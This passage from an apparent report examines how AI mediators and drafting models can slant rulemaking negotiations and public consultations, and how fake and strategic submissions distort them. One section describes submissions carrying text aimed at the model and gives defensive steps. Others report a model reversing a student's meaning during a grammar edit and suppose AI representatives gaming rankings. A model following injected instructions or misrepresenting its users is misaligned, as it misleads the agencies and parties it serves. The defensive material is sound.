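| Feminism | Against to in favour | 61% (0.4%) | 19% (0.9%) |
| Nuclear energy | Against to in favour | 27% (0.5%) | 11% (1.6%) |
| Minimum wage | Against to in favour | 10% (1.8%) | 8% (1.2%) |
| Death penalty | In favour to against | 22% (0.3%) | 11% (1.6%) |

Some of these flips are probably scoring errors, since the software misjudged more than a tenth of the human-written texts. A classifier might also score cheerful, polished prose as support. The study had no human raters to settle the question. But some flips are obvious. One person wrote sarcastically that ice cracking in summer was "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's version presented the alarm as sincere and ended with a hashtag for climate action. A mediating model could likewise rewrite an angry foundry owner's sarcasm as sincere.

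Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will edit. The models' stated opinions were only moderately correlated with the direction of their edits (0.41). For example, the models expressed positive views of atheism but tended to edit posts against it. An agency should therefore test the model by having it draft text, rather than by asking what it thinks of emission limits.

### How a small shift can spread

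Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when many people talk through the same AI. They extended the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence in which people repeatedly average their own starting opinion with what their neighbours appear to think:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × neighbours' apparent opinions

Here λ is stubbornness, from 0 to 1. The AI changes the apparent opinions. In the simplest version, it keeps a share m of each opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion that it treats as neutral. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, then:

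long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion is 50 out of 100, and the AI moves every message a tenth of the way towards 70, so m is 0.9. The one-off shift is 2 points. If λ is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, and the average opinion eventually moves by 5.7 points. In simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with 60 percent using Gemma to edit posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The opinions were simulated, so nobody has observed this amplification in people.

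Negotiators are probably much more stubborn than that, because they have instructions from their organisations. At λ = 0.8, the same formula gives a shift of only half a point. But a shared draft has no starting opinion to return to. If a model with the same pull polishes it five times and nobody objects, the draft moves from 50 to about 58.

A model's instructions can also slant its wording. Researchers audited "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the model Grok gives background on someone's post. They ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, and had GPT-5.4 classify Grok's 1,170 claims. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post, compared with more than half of the claims about pro-life posts. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 24 percentage points. They then removed the instructions one at a time. Without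 the one asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the gap was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only abortion, but the audit is a good argument for letting every party read an AI mediator's instructions, although few people would guess from that instruction alone which side it helps on abortion.

### Groups that adopt the model's words

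A group can also take on a model's vocabulary. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired players wrote separate descriptions, then saw their partner's version and a similarity score.

When agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8 percent more alike than in all-human groups, and the people's way of describing the shape prevailed. When agents made up a third, similarity fell by 23 percent, yet the agents contributed 61 percent of the final shared words. At three-quarters, agreement recovered, but the agents' way of describing the shape prevailed. About 80 percent of expressions in the human-led groups compared the shape with something familiar, such as a rabbit, compared with 5 percent in the agent-led groups, where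 typical words were "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

A furnace committee might similarly start with "fumes in the changing room on the night shift" and end up with "occupational exposure events". The broader wording isn't always bad, since a rule about the night shift would leave out the day shift. But workers at the old plant would find it harder to tell whether the phrase covered their problem. The finding is only suggestive for rulemaking, because nobody had a stake in the shape and the agents ran on a fairly small, older model. A committee would also normally have one AI mediator rather than many agents, though the proportion could still be high if most members drafted their proposals with the same chatbot.

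### Effects on co-authors and readers

People who write with a model tend to accept its wording. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the United Kingdom to write about political proposals. A model then wrote a paragraph from each person's rating, bullet points or full text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 percent of these paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the model's version to their own 63 percent of the time.

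Other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made the writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and less angry (by 3.7). In another experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI's paragraphs shifted readers' views 1.4 points more than people's own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed this little.

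*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reported a nearly 70 percent increase in neutral essays with heavy AI use, in a study where 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and those without a firm view may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

The researchers' other experiment is more relevant to a drafting committee. They gave models student essays from 2021, along with an expert's feedback, and found that the models changed the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A committee that uses a model to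 tidy negotiated text should compare the versions word by word.

A deliberately slanted model can also change what its users think. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments, with over 2,500 participants, in which people wrote short essays while a biased AI suggested how to finish their sentences. Their views moved almost half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, including those of people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called it reasonable and balanced. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed views more than ready-made arguments did.

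The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI on stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with reading an expert's account, this shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations on satellite cybersecurity but only 0.16 on science funding. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* found that slanted AI search results had a strong effect on views of ranked-choice voting, a policy chosen because it is less well known. People may be easier to sway on subjects they have rarely thought about. If so, union members who read a summary of the furnace deal are more at risk from slanted wording than the manufacturer's engineers, who are fairly safe.

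### Whether warnings and labels help

In most of these experiments, warning writers about the AI's influence didn't help. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the autocomplete study, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that his team had warned people before and after writing and "nothing helped". Röttger and colleagues told writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but the writers edited no more than before.

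Labelling messages as AI-written also did little to reduce their effect on readers' views. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for policies such as paying student athletes. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, with a difference of 0.1 points between messages labelled as AI and unlabelled ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made an article seem less accurate and lowered people's interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for it.

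*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) is the exception. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, a short warning that models can be told to persuade, and that their output may present facts selectively, cut the change in people's views by about 48 percent. Also telling people which side the model would argue made no significant difference. These participants were chatting with a model that openly argued against them, so the warning gave them something to resist. A committee using an AI mediator is closer to the situation of a person whose sentence a model has just finished, where there is no obvious opponent.

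The parties are still entitled to know when a model wrote the draft, but an agency shouldn't count on disclosure to remove the slant. Changing how the system picks its text worked better. Röttger and colleagues had the model write several versions and used software to select the one closest to the writer's own stance, which reduced the increase in apparent extremity by 55 percent. Simply telling the model to preserve the stance had no significant effect. But writers preferred the more faithful text to their own only 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent.

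### The first draft in a single-text negotiation

In a single-text negotiation, the parties amend one document instead of exchanging rival drafts. *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) describes a neutral third party who collects everyone's interests, writes a draft, asks for criticism and revises it until no one has further criticism. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher, co-author of *Getting to Yes*, and describes how President Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Egypt and Israel. Mediators can lose control of the document. charlescrawford.biz's *negotiating at summits three mistakes* (2012) quotes an American participant in the 2000 Camp David talks who thought the summit was really over on its fourth day, after trouble over a negotiating text.

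The Habermas Machine's cycle of drafts and critiques works in much the same way, so its first draft anchors the discussion, just as a model's labels anchored reviewers in the British trials. Asking for different wording takes time and uses up goodwill. Suppose a first draft of the furnace rule contains 30 small choices of wording, of which 20 favour the manufacturer and 10 the environmental group. If each side contests six of the choices that hurt it and gets half of them reversed, the count is still 20 to 10, even though the two sides bargained equally well.

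Nobody appears to have measured this effect in a real negotiation. The best indirect evidence is the low editing rate in the British writing experiment. Lawyers would certainly edit more than the volunteers did, but they would mostly look for changes to their client's obligations and might leave wording such as "may" or "compliance cost" unchanged.

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Negotiators could do the same by writing the two or three sentences that matter most to them before they see the model's draft. The mediator could also prepare two first drafts with opposite defaults, so that neither party has to argue against the only draft available.

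### The swap test

A swap test exchanges the parties' names or the order of their arguments and checks whether the model's text changes. A committee could run one in an afternoon:

1. Decide what to count before running anything. For the clause on extra time, it could be drafts that hedge the environmental group's claim about harm but not the manufacturer's claim about cost.
2. Prepare two inputs that differ in one respect. To test order, move the environmental group's submission ahead of the manufacturer's. To test names, take a sentence that either party could have written, such as "The monitors are unreliable below 30 units", and attribute it to each in turn. Swapping the names on whole submissions doesn't work well, because the content gives the author away.
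3. Run each input at least 20 times in fresh sessions, with the same model and instructions.
4. Give the drafts, shuffled, to someone who doesn't know which input produced which, and have that person do the counting.
5. Compare the two counts.

Suppose the one-sided hedge appears in 14 of 20 drafts when the manufacturer's submission comes first, and in 6 of 20 when the environmental group's does. If order made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in forty, so the model probably favours the side whose submission comes first. Repeated runs are essential because comparing one draft from each order would reveal even an effect this strong only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7). Twenty runs per order are too few to detect a small effect, since a gap of 12 against 8 or larger would appear by chance about one time in three.

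Suppose the counts are 16 and 16. The model passes, although it hedges the environmental group's claim in four drafts out of five whichever submission comes first. The test can't detect a slant present in both versions. It would also miss "compliance cost" if the phrase appeared in all 40 drafts, a biased instruction from the host, or a foundry's objection that the model always leaves out. A difference doesn't always mean that the model is unfair, either. A careful human drafter might also hedge a company's statement about its own emissions more than an independent lab's.

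People have to read the wording to find a constant slant. It helps to write a mirror version of the clause, with the default, terms, order and hedges reversed, and show both versions to each party without saying which one the model wrote. If the manufacturer will sign only one version and the environmental group only the other, the committee can go through the differences word by word and bargain over them openly.

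## Handling fake submissions and strategic participants

An AI mediator that passes every swap test can still mislead a committee if it is given false information. Outsiders can send thousands of comments under invented names, and a negotiating party can exaggerate what it wants. The documented cases of fakery come from open consultations. An impostor would find it hard to hide on a committee of 25 named members, but negotiators also watch the number of public comments, because it affects how well each side expects to do without a deal.

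### The British vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK health department asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and reduce vaping by young people. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), bots (automated programs) sent 90,835 of them, or 76 percent. The department analysed only the remaining 27,921.

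Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the case in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using the department's reports and a freedom-of-information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes their findings. None of the flagged responses contained written text. All but two answered just three multiple-choice questions, and over 99.9 percent of these three-answer responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3 percent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6 percent supported them when the flagged responses were excluded.

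The department called the identification unambiguous. It said the flagged data didn't fit the path a person takes through the form, and many responses were duplicates arriving in quick succession from a few internet addresses. But it has not disclosed its exact checks and refused to release the metadata, so Maani and Gilmore could not verify the classification.

The answers alone are weaker evidence of fake submissions than they seem. A genuine social media campaign could send thousands of people to the form to answer one question the same way, and they would truthfully say they had heard about it on social media. The technical evidence counts against this explanation, but outsiders haven't seen it. The department is still probably right, since it is hard to believe that 90,000 real people went to the form and not one typed a word.

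The study doesn't identify the technology behind the submissions. The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but a simple script could also have ticked the three boxes. No one knows who was responsible, though Maani and Gilmore thought the pattern fitted earlier tobacco industry campaigns. A tool that sorts written comments into themes would have missed these submissions because they contained no written comments.

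In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. Spangher and colleagues put the number of written comments at 25 million, many of them from mass campaigns. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of these, and one college student who supported net neutrality sent 7.7 million. An agency therefore can't assume that all fake comments favour the side with the most money.

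### Fake names, organised campaigns and AI-written letters

A fake identity is an invented person, or a real person whose name is used without their agreement. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted on a plan to phase out gas-fired water heaters and furnaces. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the senders, at least three said they had not sent comments, according to an advocates' statement in CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general LA district attorney to investigate AI* (2026). Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't show how many of the 20,000 comments were fake.

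The board rejected the plan 7 to 5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. But Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members cited the cost to property owners and manufacturers, as well as the strain on the electric grid, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

An agency should remove fake identities from every count and tell anyone whose name a sender misused. It should still check any new factual claim in the forged letters, because the claim may well be true. For example, the official test method may in fact misread small furnaces, as a forged letter claims.

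Organised campaigns differ from fake submissions because the senders are real people who may mean every word. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26 percent of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from an industry-led campaign's template. The agency needs to answer the template's argument only once, but it should record how many people sent it and who organised them.

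Payment makes it harder to judge whether people consented to the submissions made in their names. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) describes an Irish consultation in which a company allegedly rewarded people for taking part. According to Génération Sans Tabac's *Ireland*, some participants said that shop staff had submitted answers for them and that they did not know what those answers were. The department had collected no identifying information, so it could not identify any response as fraudulent.

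A real person who uses AI to write a letter has done nothing wrong, and a foundry owner with no lawyer may need the help. Who chose the arguments matters more than whether AI wrote them. In 2026 Philip Morris put up posters in tobacco shops with codes leading to an AI tool, which wrote first-person responses to a European Commission consultation on stricter tobacco rules. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) reports that only one of the eleven "important aspects" users could choose from supported stricter rules. The site belongs to an anti-smoking group, but the article summarises an investigation by two Dutch broadcasters, Pointer and NOS. The investigators also found at least 50 responses to which the tool had added anti-regulation points that the user never picked.

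The broadcasters ran over 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, software that detects AI writing. According to Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, it classed 35 percent of all the responses, and 71 percent of the 786 Dutch ones, as almost certainly written entirely by AI. The company replied that users could edit the text and always kept full control. This is weak reassurance, because people in the British writing experiment left most of the model's paragraphs unedited. But the detector can't distinguish a smoker who agrees with every sentence from one who pressed "send" to be polite to the shopkeeper.

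The agency should therefore treat letters from a company's tool as a campaign, and publish the list of arguments the tool offers alongside the number of letters. It should treat a letter that someone wrote with their own chatbot like any other letter.

### How removing duplicates can silence people

Agencies often remove duplicate text to stop one campaign from swamping the other comments. Suppose 4,000 union members send the same letter about the furnace rule, and 30 of them add a line about fumes on the night shift. If the agency keeps one copy, it counts one supporter instead of 4,000 and loses the 30 added lines. Spangher and colleagues' method carries a similar risk, because it extracts claims only from representative letters in each group of near-identical ones. That is reasonable for research, but an agency using the method could lose the details people added.

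Filtering out letters with matching text penalises campaigns that use an obvious template, but a company can get 4,000 letters past the filter by using AI to word each one differently. It is safer to look for repeat submissions by the same person. The Scottish Government's *Vaping products* describes how analysts of a consultation on vape advertising found five respondents who had sent 12 submissions between them, and kept only the latest from each.

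Officials can also dismiss real opponents by mistake. Génération Sans Tabac's *Une consultation publique sur la révision de la directive sur la taxation* (2025) reports a claim by the anti-lobbying firm Impact Unfiltered that about half of 18,480 responses to a European consultation on tobacco tax were automated. Nearly 8,000 made the same argument. An opinion piece in The Critic disputed this, citing an analysis by the harm-reduction website Clearing the Air, which used language models to examine the responses and found no sign of bots and very little repeated text. Clearing the Air isn't neutral, since Eunews (2026) lists it among the groups that campaigned in the next year's tobacco consultation.

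Neither argument settles the matter, because thousands of vapers could easily dislike a tax for the same reason, and a language model can give each fake letter its own wording. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* reports that a Commission official suspected some submissions falsely carried the names of public health experts. This is a more useful lead because the Commission can ask those experts whether they wrote the submissions.

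### Overstating a dislike

Known participants can distort a result without faking anything. Suppose three parties rate two ways of monitoring a furnace from 0 to 10, and the committee picks the one with the higher total.

| | Monthly tests | Daily monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 7 | 4 |
| Union | 5 | 7 |
| Environmental group | 4 | 7 |
| Total with honest ratings | 16 | 18 |
| Total if the manufacturer gives daily monitoring 0 | 16 | 14 |

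The manufacturer gets its way by reporting a mild dislike as a strong one. Choosing the option with the highest minimum rating doesn't prevent this, because the same lie turns a tie at 4 into a win for monthly tests. Tessler and colleagues give this weakness of ratings as a reason to use rankings. The manufacturer already ranks daily monitoring last and can't rank it any lower, so daily monitoring wins by two parties to one however much the manufacturer exaggerates its dislike.

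With three or more options, rankings can reward lying too. Suppose seven committee members rank three start dates for the furnace limit:

- Three businesses prefer year six, then four, then two.
- Two state regulators prefer year four, then six, then two.
- The union and the environmental group prefer year two, then four, then six.

If everyone votes honestly, year four wins, beating year six by 4 to 3 and year two by 5 to 2. If the businesses pretend to prefer year two to year four, year two beats year four by 5 to 2. Year four still beats year six, and year six still beats year two by 5 to 2, so the results form a circle. The Schulze method then picks year six, because year six beats year two and year two beats year four with 5 votes each, while year four's direct win over year six has only 4.

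The trick is risky because if the regulators anticipate it and put year six last, the businesses get year two, the date they wanted least. It is also easy to spot on a committee, where everyone knows the businesses don't want an early deadline, but nobody would notice it in an anonymous online vote.

### Bluffing in a private interview

Nobody appears to have tested how well an AI interviewer handles professional negotiators who bluff. The earlier furnace trade shows what they could gain by bluffing. Industry valued the deadline at 70 points and the limit at 30, while the environmental group valued the limit at 70 and the deadline at 30. In an honest trade, each side won the issue it valued more and got 70 points.

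Suppose industry tells the mediator that it values the two issues equally, at 50 points each. A mediator trying to give both sides equal scores would then calculate that industry gets only 50 points from the trade. It would move the limit one-sixth of the way towards industry's preferred number, so that both sides appeared to score 58, but industry would really score 75. Industry gains 5 points by bluffing, and the environmental group loses nearly 12.

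If both sides bluff like this, their stated priorities are identical and the mediator has no reason to suggest a trade. Splitting both issues evenly would then look as good as any other deal, but it would leave each side with 50 real points instead of 70.

Parties can bluff a human mediator too, but with a model, a company that has access to the same one could repeat the interview fifty times in private and learn which answers produce the best proposal for it. The mediator can make bluffing harder by asking for documents, such as the furnace's rebuild schedule, and by asking each party to choose between whole packages instead of assigning points. If a party claims to care equally about both issues but always picks the package with the later deadline, its choices suggest that the deadline matters more to it, although a careful bluffer will prepare for this test too.

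### Sending an AI representative

The platform *Habermolt*, whose AI agents deliberate for their users, offers some evidence on what happens when people delegate their part. An agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and can join discussions on its own. Its developers found that, within the same discussion, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 (1 means identical), compared with 0.649 when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase.

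Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. Still, agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions, and agents that users ran outside the platform were just as similar to one another. The developers suspect that the model's default tendencies were partly replacing the information it had about the user. If every party to the furnace rule sent an agent, the mediator might treat similarities between the models as agreement between the parties.

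Delegation also makes strategic behavior easier. *Habermolt*'s agents can read everyone's opinions, write candidate statements and rank the whole list, so an agent has an incentive to write a statement that wins even if it represents its user less well. An agent could also search for an advantageous false ranking much faster than a negotiator could. Users can correct anything their agent produces, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them. But a union would need to check every action before it took effect, which would remove much of the time saved.

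### Text aimed at the model

A submission can also contain text meant to influence the model that reads it. The model receives the agency's instructions and the submission as one passage, so it may treat text in the submission as instructions. It could then summarize the submitter's case more favorably or an opponent's more harshly.

The agency should treat submissions as data and try to keep the model from following any instructions they contain. The operator can mark where each submission begins and ends, tell the model to ignore instructions inside it, and process each one in a separate session so that one party's text can't affect the summary of another's. The model that reads submissions should not be able to send messages or change records, and it should answer in a fixed form, such as a list of themes with quotations. These steps limit the damage from instructions in a submission,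 but the model may still follow such instructions, so people still need to compare important summaries with the originals.

### What an agency can check

Organisations are the easiest to verify. The agency can write to a union or company at an address from a public register, instead of the one on the submission, and ask an officer to confirm the text. It should also ask who paid for the submission. The British consultation required every respondent to disclose links with the tobacco industry, and 307 reported having them. The government summarised their views but disregarded them when setting policy, citing a World Health Organization treaty. An agency negotiating a furnace rule can't disregard the manufacturer, but everyone should know if the manufacturer funds a residents' group.

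Strict identity checks on individuals would put off genuine people, especially workers who fear their employer. A lighter option is for the agency to write to a random sample of senders and ask them to confirm their comments. If 100 reply and all confirm, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 percent of the senders who would answer such a letter are fake. It should also publish the number who never replied, because invented people don't answer letters.

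The published count should list each campaign separately, with its organiser, how many people took part and how many added something of their own. The agency should also report the totals with and without suspected fakes, as Maani and Gilmore did, and let an independent auditor inspect the evidence for removing them. Up to about 5,700 of the British respondents who passed the bot checks did not support the restrictions on disposable vapes, and a filter that judged people by their answers could have deleted many of them along with the fakes.

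Officials should then read the outliers themselves. These include comments that fit no theme, comments on which two models disagree, and the lines people add to form letters. For the furnace rule, they would read 30 sentences about the night shift.

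## Turning an agreement into a lawful rule

Suppose the comments are genuine, the talks succeed, and the furnace committee agrees on one sentence: "From year five, no plant will emit more than 30 units a day, and an independent lab will take daily readings from next month." Everyone in the room knows what it means, but an inspector who wasn't there will need to know what counts as a plant, which labs are independent, and whether the limit applies while a furnace is starting up after repairs. The agency therefore has to add definitions and exceptions. It also has to publish an explanation with the rule, called a preamble, that gives the evidence that furnaces can reach 30, the cost of getting there, and the reasons for choosing 30 over another number. The committee's consensus can't replace any of this, because courts give a negotiated rule no extra deference.

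### How a fluent draft can change the deal

A model might rewrite the committee's sentence as "Beginning in year five, each affected furnace shall emit no more than an average of 30 units per day, as verified by independent monitoring, and the operator shall retain all readings for five years." This version sounds more like a regulation than the original, but it changes the agreement in five places.

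| The committee agreed | The draft has | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "no plant" | "each affected furnace" | A plant with three furnaces could emit 90 units a day, when plants now emit 100. |
| "more than 30 units a day" | "an average of 30 units per day" | A plant can exceed 30 on some days, and the draft doesn't give the averaging period. |
| "daily readings from next month" | "Beginning in year five… as verified by" | Monitoring starts about four years late and may not be daily. |
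| "an independent lab" | "independent monitoring" | The company might buy monitors from an outside supplier and run them itself. |
| Nothing | "retain all readings for five years" | Small foundries get a duty that nobody negotiated or costed. |

The late start would hurt the environmental group most, because it accepted year five in return for readings it could trust. The duty to keep records may well be sensible, but the agency should propose it openly and include it in the cost estimate.

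To catch such changes, the agency can list every duty in the agreed sentence (who must do what, from when, and how it will be measured), make the same list for the draft, and compare the two. A model can do the first comparison, but the negotiators should check it. A negotiated rule has an advantage here because up to 25 people already know what the sentence should mean, but they need to see the final wording, not just a summary.

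### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from agency records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. This is the most ambitious known plan for AI drafting, though it didn't involve negotiation. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

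More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Another recalled him describing most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". The presenter gave Gemini a topic from the audience, and it produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one staff member remembered that the regulatory text seemed to be missing. If the same thing happened with the furnace rule, the draft would contain pages of explanation but wouldn't set a limit.

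There is good evidence that the department's leaders wanted to do this, but much less evidence of what they have done. A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Zerzan called the department the first agency "fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Two of the administration's senior technology officials were sceptical, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

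The uses reported since then are more modest. In August, Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the department's AI plans include sorting comments and detecting their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal. These tools don't write rules, but they could still do harm if they miss an argument.

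Outsiders can't tell whether the aviation rule has come out. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law scholar at Ohio State University, writes in an abstract that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

### The proposal to repeal half of all rules

An earlier proposal was to use AI to choose which federal regulations to remove. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. The presentation called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations and to draft the paperwork for lawyers to edit.

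DOGE associates at the housing department built a tool called SweetREX. Skerry (2026) explains in *Don't Believe the Hype* that it looks for sections of regulations that no statute requires, then speeds up the process of changing them. Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

Whether a statute requires a section is a poor test of whether to repeal it. Suppose Congress tells the agency to limit furnace fumes but doesn't mention daily monitoring. The tool could mark the monitoring clause for removal, although nobody can enforce the limit without it. To repeal a rule, an agency also generally has to go through notice and comment and give good reasons. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the Transportation Department's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the department had not properly considered requiring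 airbags alone.

SweetREX was still in development in August 2025. In *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, Skerry found it unclear whether any agency had used the tool. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued four agencies in October 2025 for records about SweetREX and the wider use of AI in deregulation. The case was unresolved in May 2026. The Treasury has reported its own tool that can identify rules for repeal and draft the documents, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). There is no public sign that AI has helped to repeal close to half of federal rules.

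### What American law requires

No court appears to have decided whether an agency may let a model write a rule, but the agency's ordinary duties still apply. Under the Supreme Court's test, a rule fails as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Courts also insist that responsibility for a policy lies "with the agency rather than the computer".

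An agency must answer significant comments, so a model's omissions can become a legal problem. If the model's summary leaves out the foundry owner's point about the test method, the agency won't answer it in the preamble, and a court could strike down the rule. In the essay on first principles, Ascher warns that checking a summary of thousands of comments might mean reading them all again. One suggestion is to run the model on past rulemakings and compare its summaries with the agency's own analysis. That would show how often the model misses points, but the agency still wouldn't know which ones it missed in the current rulemaking.

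The agency must also disclose the studies and data behind its rule. A model can draw on its training data, which isn't in the rulemaking record. If it cites a study that nobody submitted to support the limit of 30, officials need to find the study, read it and add it to the record, or remove the claim. Goodwin and Salem, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, go further and argue that the agency and the court need to know how the model was trained to judge whether it was exposed to improper factors. They add that the rules for buying commercial software make this information harder to get. Requiring it seems excessive when officials have checked every reason themselves, since nobody asks for similar information about a junior lawyer's education. The argument is stronger when the model recommends the limit.

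A negotiating committee is also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership, advance notice of meetings and public access to committee papers, including drafts. Those would presumably include drafts that a model writes for the full committee. The Act applies when a group gives an agency collective advice, but not when the agency consults people one by one. An agency that had a model interview twelve organisations separately and merge their answers into a joint recommendation would fall between these two cases, so it would be safer to set up a committee under the Act.

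The closest court ruling so far is *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), in which a federal district court temporarily blocked new conditions on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The judge found the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" because it imposed unexplained criteria and departed from what Congress had funded. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that the department had also cited seven articles, two of which appeared to be invented and three of which were not in the journals named. The judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

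A false citation is a defect whoever wrote it, so a challenger doesn't need to prove that AI did. A polished rule that officials approved without thinking is much harder to challenge. Ascher considers it reasonable, though untested, to argue that an agency can't meet its duties by rubber-stamping a model's output. But the challenger has to know that the agency used a model, and Dooling points out that agencies don't disclose this and that AI text can pass unnoticed. Under the "presumption of regularity", courts also assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Another article on Notice & Comment suggests that commenters ask the agency whether it used AI, since it probably owes them a reasoned reply.

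Official guidance offers little help with using AI to draft rules. The White House's 2025 orders, budget office memo and AI Action Plan urged agencies to adopt AI faster, but ProPublica notes that none of them explicitly called for using it to write regulations. ACUS, which advises federal agencies on procedure, has recommended practices for the narrower job of using software to find outdated or redundant rules, typos and wrong cross-references in existing regulations.

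### What British law requires

British public bodies have no general duty to consult. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *Policy Squared?*, explains that a duty can arise from a statute, a clear promise, an established practice, or circumstances where failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. Once a body consults, the courts apply four requirements known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough information for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account before deciding.

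Conscientious consideration doesn't require a minister to read every response, and officials have always summarised them. An accurate summary from a model might serve just as well. But a minister who relied on uncorrected labels, such as Consult's mistaken "No reason given" in the Scottish trial, would struggle to show that anyone had considered respondents' reasons.

The government wants to consult less often. In September 2026 a letter to ministers criticised "an industry of dither and delay", and a government announcement said needless consultations had held up measures such as adding folic acid to flour. Under the proposals, ministers would consult only where a statute requires it, where not consulting would be conspicuously unfair, or where they see a good case for it. The proposals seem aimed at duties to consult that arise from promises and established practice, though Kumar-Banerjee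 doubts they would narrow the law much.

Dropping the consultation on a negotiated rule would be a mistake even where the law allows it. The small foundries may not have been represented on the committee, and the consultation would be their first chance to object. It would also let people outside the committee notice that the monitoring now starts in year five.

### Who exercises the judgement

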